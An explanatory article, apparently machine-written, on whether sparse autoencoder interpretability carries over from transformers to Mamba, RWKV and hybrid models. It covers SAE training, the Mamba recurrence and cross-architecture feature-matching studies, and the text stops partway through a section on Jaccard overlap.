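# Whether sparse autoencoder interpretability carries over from transformers to state-space and other non-transformer architectures

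## What sparse autoencoders do and how state-space models differ from transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside a language model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often name what activates a direction, such as apostrophes or references to court cases. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by analysing its internal computation. Researchers developed it on transformers, which were introduced in 2017 and have dominated language modelling for most of the time since.

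Many newer models are not pure transformers. State-space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best-known family, keep information about earlier text in a fixed-size memory instead of looking back over the whole text, and a growing number of language models mix SSM and transformer layers. One practical question is whether the usual recipe for training SAEs produces anything usable on these models. The answer also bears on the scientific question of whether networks with different architectures learn the same things.

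### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which its layers revise one after another. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. Studying one number, or neuron, at a time by looking for the texts that make it large works badly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

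The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more than d features must let some directions overlap, and overlapping directions interfere with one another. The interference does little harm as long as each feature is rarely active, because two overlapping features will then seldom be active together. If features are that rare, each activation vector is a sum of only a few unknown directions, and one can search for a set of directions from which all the vectors can be built this way. Superposition is still a hypothesis, but the search makes sense only if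 something like it is true.

An SAE carries out the search with two matrices. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation vector of d numbers, and z is a longer vector of n numbers giving the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, so the second line multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds the results to form the reconstruction x̂. A feature is one of these directions together with the inputs on which it is active, and the dictionary is the set of all features one SAE has learned.

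With n larger than d, rebuilding x is easy and by itself uninformative. Training therefore has to force most of z to zero. The older method adds a penalty to the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ, which controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Shu and colleagues note that a high λ loses information, while a low one leaves too many features active for a person to interpret. The newer method, Top-k, keeps the k largest strengths at each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone.

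A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model's vectors have three numbers and the dictionary has four features, with directions

f₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), f₂ = (0, 0, 1), f₃ = (0.8, −0.6, 0), f₄ = (−0.6, 0, −0.8).

The first three directions are perpendicular to one another. The fourth has to overlap with them because there is no perpendicular direction left. The vector x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0) has three numbers well above zero, none of which is informative alone. If the biases are zero and the encoder's matrix is the transpose of the decoder's, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, the encoder computes the dot product of x with each direction. The results are 2.0, 1.0, 0 and −1.52, and ReLU turns the last one into zero. The decoder then computes 2.0 · f₁ + 1.0 · f₂ = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), which reconstructs x exactly from two of the four features.

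The example also shows a flaw in the L1 penalty. With λ = 0.1, the exact answer has a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the encoder's outputs were 1.95 and 0.95 instead, the squared error would rise to 0.005 but the penalty would fall to 0.29, for a smaller total of 0.295. The penalty therefore leads an SAE to underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the true strengths and has a loss of zero, although with k = 1 it would discard f₂ and leave a squared error of 1. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer Top-k. They also found that Top-k reconstructs better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and that the gap widens with scale.

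Overlapping features interfere when they are active together. If the model combines f₁ at strength 2 with f₄ at strength 1, the same encoder outputs 1.64 and 0.28, and the squared error is about 0.46. Separate encoder weights can correct some of this. But the less sparse the underlying features are, the more often overlapping features will be active together, and the worse a dictionary will be.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In their main interpretability comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used twice as many features as dimensions, on small transformers from the open Pythia family whose vectors have 512 or 1,024 numbers. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million features on GPT-4. In large dictionaries, many features "die", meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest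 dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

One reason to expect SAEs to transfer to other architectures is that their loss depends only on the input vector x, its reconstruction x̂ and the feature activations z. It has no term for attention, layers or word order, so Cunningham and colleagues could apply the same procedure to several places inside a transformer, and researchers can apply it to Mamba without changing the training code. But this does not guarantee that Mamba's vectors are sums of a few directions. An SAE also processes each vector separately, without access to its neighbours in the text. That is a mild restriction if the vector describes one token, but perhaps a serious one if it combines information from thousands.

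### From the transformer layer to the Mamba block

Transformers and state-space models both have a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A transformer layer adds to it twice. First, attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights and adds the weighted sum of the values. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately and adds its output. To generate text, the model must store the keys and values of all tokens so far.

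This takes a lot of compute and memory, but it is also why attention is so good at looking things up. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe sequence models in terms of compression. Attention does not compress the context, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent model has a state of fixed size, so each step takes the same small amount of compute, but the model can use only the information about the past that its state has preserved.

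A Mamba block handles one token in five steps.

1. Two linear projections read the normalised residual stream and expand it, by a factor of two in Gu and Dao's models, into a main branch and a gate branch.
2. On the main branch a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. [*From Markov to Laplace*-style descriptions call this local memory.]
3. The selective recurrence updates the state and reads from it.
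4. The gate branch passes through a smooth nonlinear function, and the block multiplies the result, number by number, with what the recurrence has produced.
5. A last projection shrinks the product to the width of the residual stream and adds it there.

The recurrence is what sets the block apart:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the recurrent state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ controls how much of the old state is kept, and Cₜ controls what the block reads out. The term Bₜ xₜ is the write, the update that one token adds to the state. In older state-space models, Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ are the same for every token. Mamba is called selective because Gu and Dao made them depend on the current input. Bₜ and Cₜ are linear functions of the input, and Aₜ equals exp(Δₜ A), where A is a learned constant and the step size Δₜ depends on the token.

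Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, the update reduces to

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

with a gate gₜ between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the input. If the state is 5 and the input is 10, a gate of 0.1 gives a new state of 5.5 and a gate of 0.9 gives 9.5. The model can thus skip a filler word almost entirely, or wipe its memory at the start of a new document.

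Writing the recurrence out over three tokens, from an empty state, makes the contrast with attention plainer:

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Every earlier token still contributes to the state, with a weight that depends on the tokens since, but the state stores only the sum. At the third token, attention can read the first token's key and value directly, while Mamba can use only what C₃ extracts from that sum.

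Selectivity matters a great deal for some tasks, such as selective copying, where a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at irregular distances among irrelevant ones. Gu and Dao found that, inside the same Mamba block, the selective recurrence reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for a recurrence with constant parameters and 28.4% for Hyena, a long convolution with a fixed filter.

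Two details complicate comparisons with transformers. The original Mamba has no separate MLP, and two of its blocks match the parameters of one transformer layer, so the same layer number does not correspond to the same depth in both. Mamba's state is also much larger than the residual stream, because each channel of the expanded main branch keeps N numbers. With a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, an expansion factor of two and N = 16, one block would carry 32,000 numbers from token to token.

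Later designs are broadly similar. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes Mamba-2 as using the same order of operations, with a single input-dependent number between 0 and 1 as the decay. RWKV, another recurrent family, alternates a module that mixes information across time with one that resembles an MLP. Many newer recurrent layers store their state as a matrix.

### Hybrid models in current use

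Pure recurrent models are known to be weak at exact recall. Hybrid models, the common remedy, interleave recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released examples. The Granite models in the paper's experiments have four attention layers out of 40, while Qwen3.5 has one for every three recurrent layers.

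In the hybrid models that Zeng and colleagues tested, an attention layer retrieves information from the prompt, but the recurrent layers before it determine what it looks up. They gave the models a list of eight key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. When they removed the first block of recurrent layers from Qwen3.5-9B and left every attention layer intact, accuracy fell to 0.01. They also copied the output of a later recurrent block, at the final token, from one prompt into a second prompt that asked about a different key. In 99% of cases, the model then gave the value for the first prompt's key. An account of such a model that leaves out the recurrent layers will therefore miss part of the mechanism.

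In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) list 59 model releases up to September 2026. They label 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 as hybrid, but their label also covers models that combine two kinds of attention and have no recurrent layer. Models with recurrent layers account for 9 of the 27 releases from 2026, 6 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 combined, and none of the 6 from the two years before. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand, so these proportions are not market shares. They also separately compare 11 high-performing open-weight models, of which five have recurrent layers and all 11 use some form of attention.

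The five include Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 recurrent layers among its 93, and the same 69 in its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026. Results on pure Mamba models are therefore indirect evidence about the systems now in use, which can still use attention even if most of their layers are recurrent.

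### Where a dictionary can attach

To train an SAE on a Mamba model, a researcher has to choose which vectors to collect, and there are three main candidates.

The residual stream is the easiest place to apply a sparse autoencoder. It has the same form in Mamba and transformers, one fixed-width vector per token, so existing tools apply directly. It is also the least specific to Mamba, because it contains the contributions of all earlier blocks, not just those of one recurrence.

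The block output is the vector that a block adds to the residual stream after the recurrence, the gate and the last projection. A dictionary trained on it describes what that block contributes, and is the counterpart of a dictionary trained on the output of an attention layer.

The recurrent state of a state-space model has no close counterpart in a transformer. It is large, persists from token to token, and holds a decaying sum of many writes. Even if each write were a sum of a few features, the state after a thousand tokens might not be. The sparsity assumption is most open to doubt for this state, and the success of sparse autoencoders on the residual stream is weak evidence that the assumption holds for the state too.

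### Four meanings of "transfer"

Studies that report that SAEs do or do not transfer to a new architecture often measure different things. Four claims need separating.

The weakest claim is that an SAE reconstructs the new model's vectors about as well as a transformer's at the same sparsity. Sparsity has to match because any SAE reconstructs better when it can use more features. A common test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much its predictions worsen, compared with setting the vector to zero. By this measure, the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet the resulting predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. That damage may also differ between a transformer and an SSM,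 so equal percentages need not mean equal quality.

Researchers also claim that the features are interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict, from the description alone, where the feature would be active in other text. They scored each feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Their features scored higher on average than those from several older decomposition methods, but the first five in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, and the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. Gao and colleagues add that a description can score well even when it is too broad. Their example is a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", where a description covering every "stop" still scores well.

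Neither claim implies that the two architectures have the same features. That is a separate hypothesis, called universality, which holds that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. Two dictionaries can both be readable and still split the same data into different features. Testing for agreement requires a way to pair features across models. It also requires a baseline, because even two training runs of one architecture from different seeds (random starting points) will not agree perfectly.

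Features can also give causal control, meaning that editing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way its description predicts. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted an apostrophe feature from a Pythia model, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely. They also swapped features between pairs of sentences that differed in one name, and measured how close the edited predictions came to the target using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their features needed fewer edits than principal components to get equally close. In an SSM, an edit has an extra route to later tokens, because a change to the residual stream at one token enters the state of the blocks above and can persist there.

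An SAE can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active feature, by having a direction for each possible vector, but it would explain nothing. A feature may also have a clear description but no effect on the model's output.

### The first transfer tests on Mamba and RWKV

Researchers were asking whether interpretability methods transfer between architectures before the first sparse autoencoder dictionaries for SSMs. Mamba and RWKV had begun to match transformers of equal size, so Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, wanted to know whether methods designed for transformers would also work on other architectures. Their paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, examined three tools other than sparse autoencoders.

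Paulo and colleagues first tested steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is the average residual-stream vector from answers that show a behaviour minus the average from answers that do not. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same data, across seven behaviours. The largest shift in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. RWKV-v5 7b likewise responded less than Llama-2-7b on some behaviours, though more consistently across layers. These figures are for the best layer at each steering strength, so they overstate how well steering typically works in both architectures.

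They also added the difference vector to the recurrent state, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer. Adding it once, just before the reply, was enough to make RWKV tell its story about a dog in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers suggest this is because steering the stream already alters the state.

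The next tool was the tuned lens, which trains a linear map for each layer to read off the model's intermediate prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. Predictions from Mamba's early layers were worse than those from the other models' early layers, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba's use of the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, a choice unrelated to recurrence. Differences between models, including differences between their dictionaries, may therefore not be due to architecture.

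In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the right answer could still be recovered from inside the model. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Averaged over probing methods and tasks, Mamba scored 0.71 and the BTLM transformer 0.67, but both were near chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. Mamba did slightly worse than BTLM in a related test that used the probes' outputs to detect unusual prompts.

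Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools work largely without modification. That conclusion is fair, but all of their methods except state steering operate on the residual stream, which Mamba and transformers both have. They note that the tuned lens conceptually requires only layers that add their output to a normalised stream. They did not try to trace circuits, and they trained no SAEs. They showed that some concepts have usable linear directions in a recurrent model's residual stream, but an SAE must represent the whole vector as a sum of a few such directions.

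## Matching the features of Mamba and Pythia

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer and a state-space model learn the same features, a property called universality. As far as the researchers knew, they were the first to compare the two architectures using SAEs.

Wang and colleagues chose two small models that differ mainly in architecture, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer, and have a residual stream of 768 numbers. Pythia has more parameters mostly because it uses separate matrices to embed and to predict tokens. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 features on the residual stream after every block. Pythia has 12 blocks and Mamba has 24, which gives about 295,000 Pythia features and 590,000 Mamba features.

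### Maximum pairwise Pearson correlation

The directions of these features are not comparable across models. Each model learned its own coordinates during training, so the hundredth number in Pythia's residual stream has nothing to do with the hundredth in Mamba's. Wang and colleagues therefore compared when the features are active. They ran the same 1 million tokens through both models and recorded the strength of every feature at every token. For each Pythia feature, they computed the Pearson correlation between its record and the record of every Mamba feature in every layer, and kept the highest value:

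ρᵢ = maxⱼ Σₜ (vᵢₜ − v̄ᵢ)(wⱼₜ − w̄ⱼ) / √( Σₜ (vᵢₜ − v̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (wⱼₜ − w̄ⱼ)² )

Here vᵢₜ is the strength of Pythia feature i at token t, wⱼₜ is the strength of Mamba feature j at the same token, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. The result is the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation of feature i.

Suppose a Pythia feature has strengths (0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0) over six tokens, and the only two Mamba features have strengths (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0). Each feature's average strength is 1. Subtracting it gives (−1, 3, −1, −1, 1, −1) for the Pythia feature and (−1, 1, −1, −1, 3, −1) for the first Mamba feature. The products of these values sum to 10 and the squares in each list sum to 14, so the correlation is 10/14, or about 0.71. For the second Mamba feature, the products sum to zero, so the correlation is zero. The Pythia feature's score is the higher of the two correlations,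 0.71.

In this example, the best match is active on the same two tokens as the Pythia feature. Their correlation is only 0.71 because the two features are strongest on different tokens. If the best match's strengths had been (0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0), half of Pythia's at every token, the correlation would have been 1.

Several Pythia features can have the same Mamba feature as their best match, so a high average match score does not establish that the two dictionaries correspond one to one. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares language models of different sizes, describes a stricter alternative that uses each feature at most once.

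### The baselines, the ceilings and the result

The highest of 590,000 correlations will be above zero even if the features are unrelated. To see how far above, Wang and colleagues replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that chance would produce an average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. They also paired individual neurons in Pythia's MLPs with their nearest equivalents in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.291, and fewer than 15% of neurons exceeded 0.4.

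Because changing the seed alone causes some disagreement, Wang and colleagues also measured two ceilings, which they call skylines. For the model-seed ceiling, they matched Pythia's features to those of a Pythia model trained from a different seed. For the SAE-seed ceiling, they kept the same Pythia model and trained a second set of SAEs on it. A comparison with Mamba involves both kinds of randomness plus the change of architecture, so it should score lowest.

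The average match was slightly lower for Mamba (0.681) than for the other Pythia seed (0.725) and the other SAE seed (0.806). Over 55% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7 in Mamba, and over 25% had one above 0.95. The preprint (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives higher averages of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81, in the same order, with over 30% of features above 0.95, because it used a different collection of web text, OpenWebText. The published version includes both collections and several other variations.

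| Setting | Mamba | Other Pythia model | Other SAE seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Twice as many features per SAE | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The order is the same in every row. In the main experiment, the Mamba average is 0.319 below 1. Retraining the SAE accounts for 0.194 of that gap, changing the Pythia seed for another 0.081, and changing the architecture for only 0.044. Correlations do not strictly add up like this, but the architecture clearly matters less here than the randomness of SAE training.

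All three averages are higher for the larger models, so the agreement is not peculiar to very small models. But the averages for Mamba and the other Pythia model differ by 0.055, more than the 0.031 between that Pythia model and the other SAE seed. Architecture may account for more of the remaining difference as models grow. The larger gap may also be an artefact of the comparison, because the second transformer was the v0 release of Pythia-2.8B, which may not differ from the first in the way that two seeds do. One larger pair of models is not enough to decide between these explanations.

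Matched features also tend to sit at the same relative depth. The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer l is most often near Mamba's layer 2l, as one would expect if both models process text in similar stages and Mamba spreads them over twice as many blocks. Pythia's last layer is an exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that its residual stream differs enough to make the SAE there worse.

### Simple features match best

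The average correlation of 0.681 would be weaker evidence that the two models learn similar features if it came mainly from features that any language model must have. Wang and colleagues examined matched pairs by hand and found that correlations near 1 belong mostly to very simple features, which are active on a single token such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word prefix. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. In one pair, both features respond to the phrase "more or less", with a correlation of 0.83. In another, both respond to titles and kinds of works such as books and treatises, but the correlation is only 0.355. Most features with correlations below 0.2 had no discernible pattern.

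The toy example shows why this happens. A feature for the token "(" can vary little in strength, whereas two features for "intellectual works" can be active on much the same passages but differ in which ones activate them most strongly. A low correlation can therefore mean either that Mamba lacks the concept or that it has the concept but its feature's strength varies differently across examples, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any individual feature as specific to one architecture.

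To check the pattern on more features, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the ten examples that activated it most strongly. Simpler features did match better, both in Mamba and in the other Pythia model. The ratings are rough, though. GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 of the same features.

To account for complexity, Wang and colleagues take each Pythia feature's best correlation in Mamba and subtract its best correlation in the other Pythia model. A feature with a broad theme should be about equally hard to match in both, so the difference should mostly reflect the architecture. The difference was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of features, and within 0.05 of zero for over 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this 60% are consistently present in both architectures.

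This answers part of the objection, because complex features no longer count against Mamba just for being complex. But a difference near zero is weak evidence when both scores are very high or very low. A comma feature might score 0.98 in the other Pythia model and 0.97 in Mamba because any model with that tokenizer has to distinguish commas. A meaningless feature might score 0.15 in both, and since the difference is zero, it would count toward the 60% even though neither model has a counterpart. The informative features are in between. They are complex enough to be interesting, but score high enough in the other Pythia model that a lower score in Mamba would be noticeable. The 60% figure pools them with all the others. Mamba also has twice as many candidates for each match as the other Pythia model, which if anything raises its scores.

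An untrained Mamba model would have been a useful further control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. Every model receives the identity of the current token as input, so an SAE on an untrained Mamba could well contain single-token features that match Pythia's. The random baseline of Wang and colleagues randomizes the SAE and not the model, so it rules out chance as the explanation for 0.681 but does not show how much of the agreement depends on what the models have learned.

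A crosscoder might be better at finding differences. It is a single SAE trained on two models at once, with a direction in each model for every feature. Wang and colleagues warn that it too could mistake a shared concept for two different ones if the models grade examples differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a version that makes room for differences by reserving some features for one model and fixing their directions in the other at zero. One would still have to check that a reserved feature has no close counterpart in the other model.

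### The direction of matching matters

Wang and colleagues also ran the matching in reverse, looking for each Mamba feature's best match in Pythia. The average rose from 0.68 to 0.74. Between the two Pythia seeds, the averages were almost the same in both directions (0.72 and 0.71).

The reverse score is higher than the ceiling for Pythia, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having a larger share of simple features. The first seven of Mamba's 24 blocks match mainly the first three of Pythia's 12, so the early, token-level stage takes up a somewhat larger fraction of Mamba than of Pythia. The higher score cannot mean that Mamba resembles Pythia more than another Pythia does. The proper ceiling for this direction would come from a second Mamba model trained from another seed, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

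They repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M and found an even larger effect of direction. Pythia's features had an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, but RWKV's features averaged only 0.49 in Pythia. Between the two recurrent models, the average was 0.71 starting from Mamba's features and 0.55 starting from RWKV's. Mamba's features therefore average above 0.7 against either of the other models, Pythia's between 0.6 and 0.7, and RWKV's around 0.5. These averages depend more on which model's features one starts with than on which two architectures one compares.

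In the preprint, Wang and colleagues say that RWKV's lower scores may be due to SAE training or some unknown factor, and they decline to conclude that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is. That caution is justified, because RWKV would also score lower if its dictionaries happened to contain more noisy features. The RWKV results do support the weaker claim that the match between a transformer and a recurrent model is not unique to Mamba.

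### Dictionaries that differ by seed alone

Retraining the SAE on an unchanged model reduced feature similarity more than any other step in the comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied this effect directly. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, the transformer that Wang and colleagues used. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed.

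Because both dictionaries describe the same vectors, their directions can be compared directly by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features were shared by this measure, and 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B.

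A feature can be readable and reflect something real in the text, yet be missing from a second dictionary for the same model. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words.

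The 42% figure seems hard to square with the SAE-seed ceiling of 0.806, partly because the first is a share above a threshold and the second is an average correlation, which can be high even when many matches are poor. Another reason is that Wang and colleagues accepted matches from any layer. The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty vary less by seed than Top-k ones, and Wang and colleagues' ceiling likewise fell to 0.726 with Top-k. But an L1 penalty does not guarantee reproducible features. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features, reports an average similarity of only about 0.47 between runs for an L1 SAE on another layer of Pythia-160M.

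Matching features by direction and matching them by activity give similar results where the two can be compared. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) paired features by direction across seeds of a small Pythia model, then correlated their activity. For features with a close partner in every other run, the median correlation was 0.90, while the second-best candidate scored 0.03 or less. High correlation is therefore a reasonable substitute for matching directions, at least within one model.

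A strong match between a Mamba feature and a Pythia feature is good evidence that both dictionaries contain the feature, but a missing match is poor evidence that one model lacks it. Suppose two models had exactly the same features and each SAE run recovered any given feature 70% of the time. About 30% of the features in one dictionary would then have no partner in the other, and would wrongly appear to be specific to one architecture.

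Training several SAEs per model reduces misses much less than it would if the misses were independent. In that case, a feature would be absent from five such dictionaries only 0.2% of the time. Paulo and Belrose found that, with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, based on 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. Many features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and few were in between. Repeated runs therefore help to identify the reliable features but do little to find matches for the rest.

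Gerasimov and colleagues also show that the unreliable features matter less. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many as in the comparison with reliable features. They were also active less often, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. As a group, though, they occupied much the same subspace in every run, which an SAE may divide along different axes each time. Some of Pythia's unmatched features may similarly represent, as a group, the same information as a group of Mamba features. Correlating individual pairs of features would not reveal this.

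Simple features do not always match best. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds, single-token features had a lower average correlation than slightly more complex ones. Single-token features had the correlations closest to 1, but they also seem to make up many of the features that failed to reappear.

Training choices can greatly change how many features match between SAEs. Lim and colleagues found that about 64% of features were stable across three seeds with k = 64, but only 3.4% with k = 256, where most features had died or almost never became active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already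 close to the reference with 5 million. A Mamba SAE and a Pythia SAE can therefore both reconstruct well but have different features because one needed more training or a different sparsity.

Agreement between dictionaries does not prove that the models use those features, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE types on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. SAEs trained on two different models could therefore agree because they make the same mistake. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is evidence that Mamba and Pythia yield similar dictionaries, but it does not show that the two models compute with the same features.

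### Comparing the arrangement of features

Matching features one at a time also ignores how they relate to one another. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a weaker form of universality, in which individual features may differ but their overall arrangement is similar. They paired features by activation correlation, as Wang and colleagues did, and used the pairs to line up the two sets of decoder directions. They then used SVCCA to measure how well one set could be linearly mapped onto the other. SVCCA allows for rotation, so the models don't need to share coordinates.

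The score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features. Some groups of features aligned especially well. Between two small Pythia models, emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs within the group.

These scores cover a selected minority of features, because Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that were active mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs without a shared keyword among their top tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained. The researchers also found that good individual matches do not guarantee a similar arrangement. For example, a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. We therefore can't tell from the average of 0.681 for Mamba whether its features are arranged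 like Pythia's. Lan and colleagues compared only transformers, but their method requires just a common tokenizer, so it would suit Pythia and Mamba.

### Evidence from later and larger comparisons

The best evidence on scale is Wang and colleagues' own test at 2.8 billion parameters. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also reports broad agreement between Mamba and Pythia, but used small models and a different measure of overlap. The models in both studies are far smaller than the hybrid models now in use.

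*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares Mamba with four transformers without using SAEs, by checking whether inputs that are close neighbours in one model are also close neighbours in another. At 75% of the models' depth, pairs that include Mamba agreed almost as well as pairs of transformers. At the final layer the gap was larger. On one set of inputs, pairs with Mamba had an average match rate of 0.230, against 0.388 for pairs of transformers, though even the weakest pair was at least 35 times above chance. Three of the four transformers reorganized their representations sharply on entering the last layer, and in a similar direction. Mamba's representations changed only mildly and did not shift the same way. Matching by depth also broke down at the last layer for Pythia, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the poor matches there. An average over all layers, like the 0.681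 for Mamba, can hide a real difference of this kind at the end of the network.

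## Two Mamba studies with opposite results

Wang and colleagues found that a transformer and a state-space model of similar size have broadly similar features. Two other studies, both from 2026, measured the similarity as a percentage and got opposite results. Nagaraj and three co-authors report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with features in a transformer. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that only 5% of features transfer. Both teams used the 130-million-parameter Mamba. We can learn little from either percentage, because the 99.98% depends on a cut-off that an unknown share of features would pass by chance, and the procedure behind the 5% has not been published.

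### Jaccard overlap and the 99.98% figure

Nagaraj's team compared Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia, using the residual stream near the middle of each model. They used a public SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia. They found no suitable public SAE for Mamba, so they trained one with an L1 penalty and 12,288 features. They then recorded only whether each feature was active on each token, counting any activation above zero as active.

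To compare two such records, they used the Jaccard similarity:

J(m, p) = |aₘ ∩ aₚ| / |aₘ ∪ aₚ|

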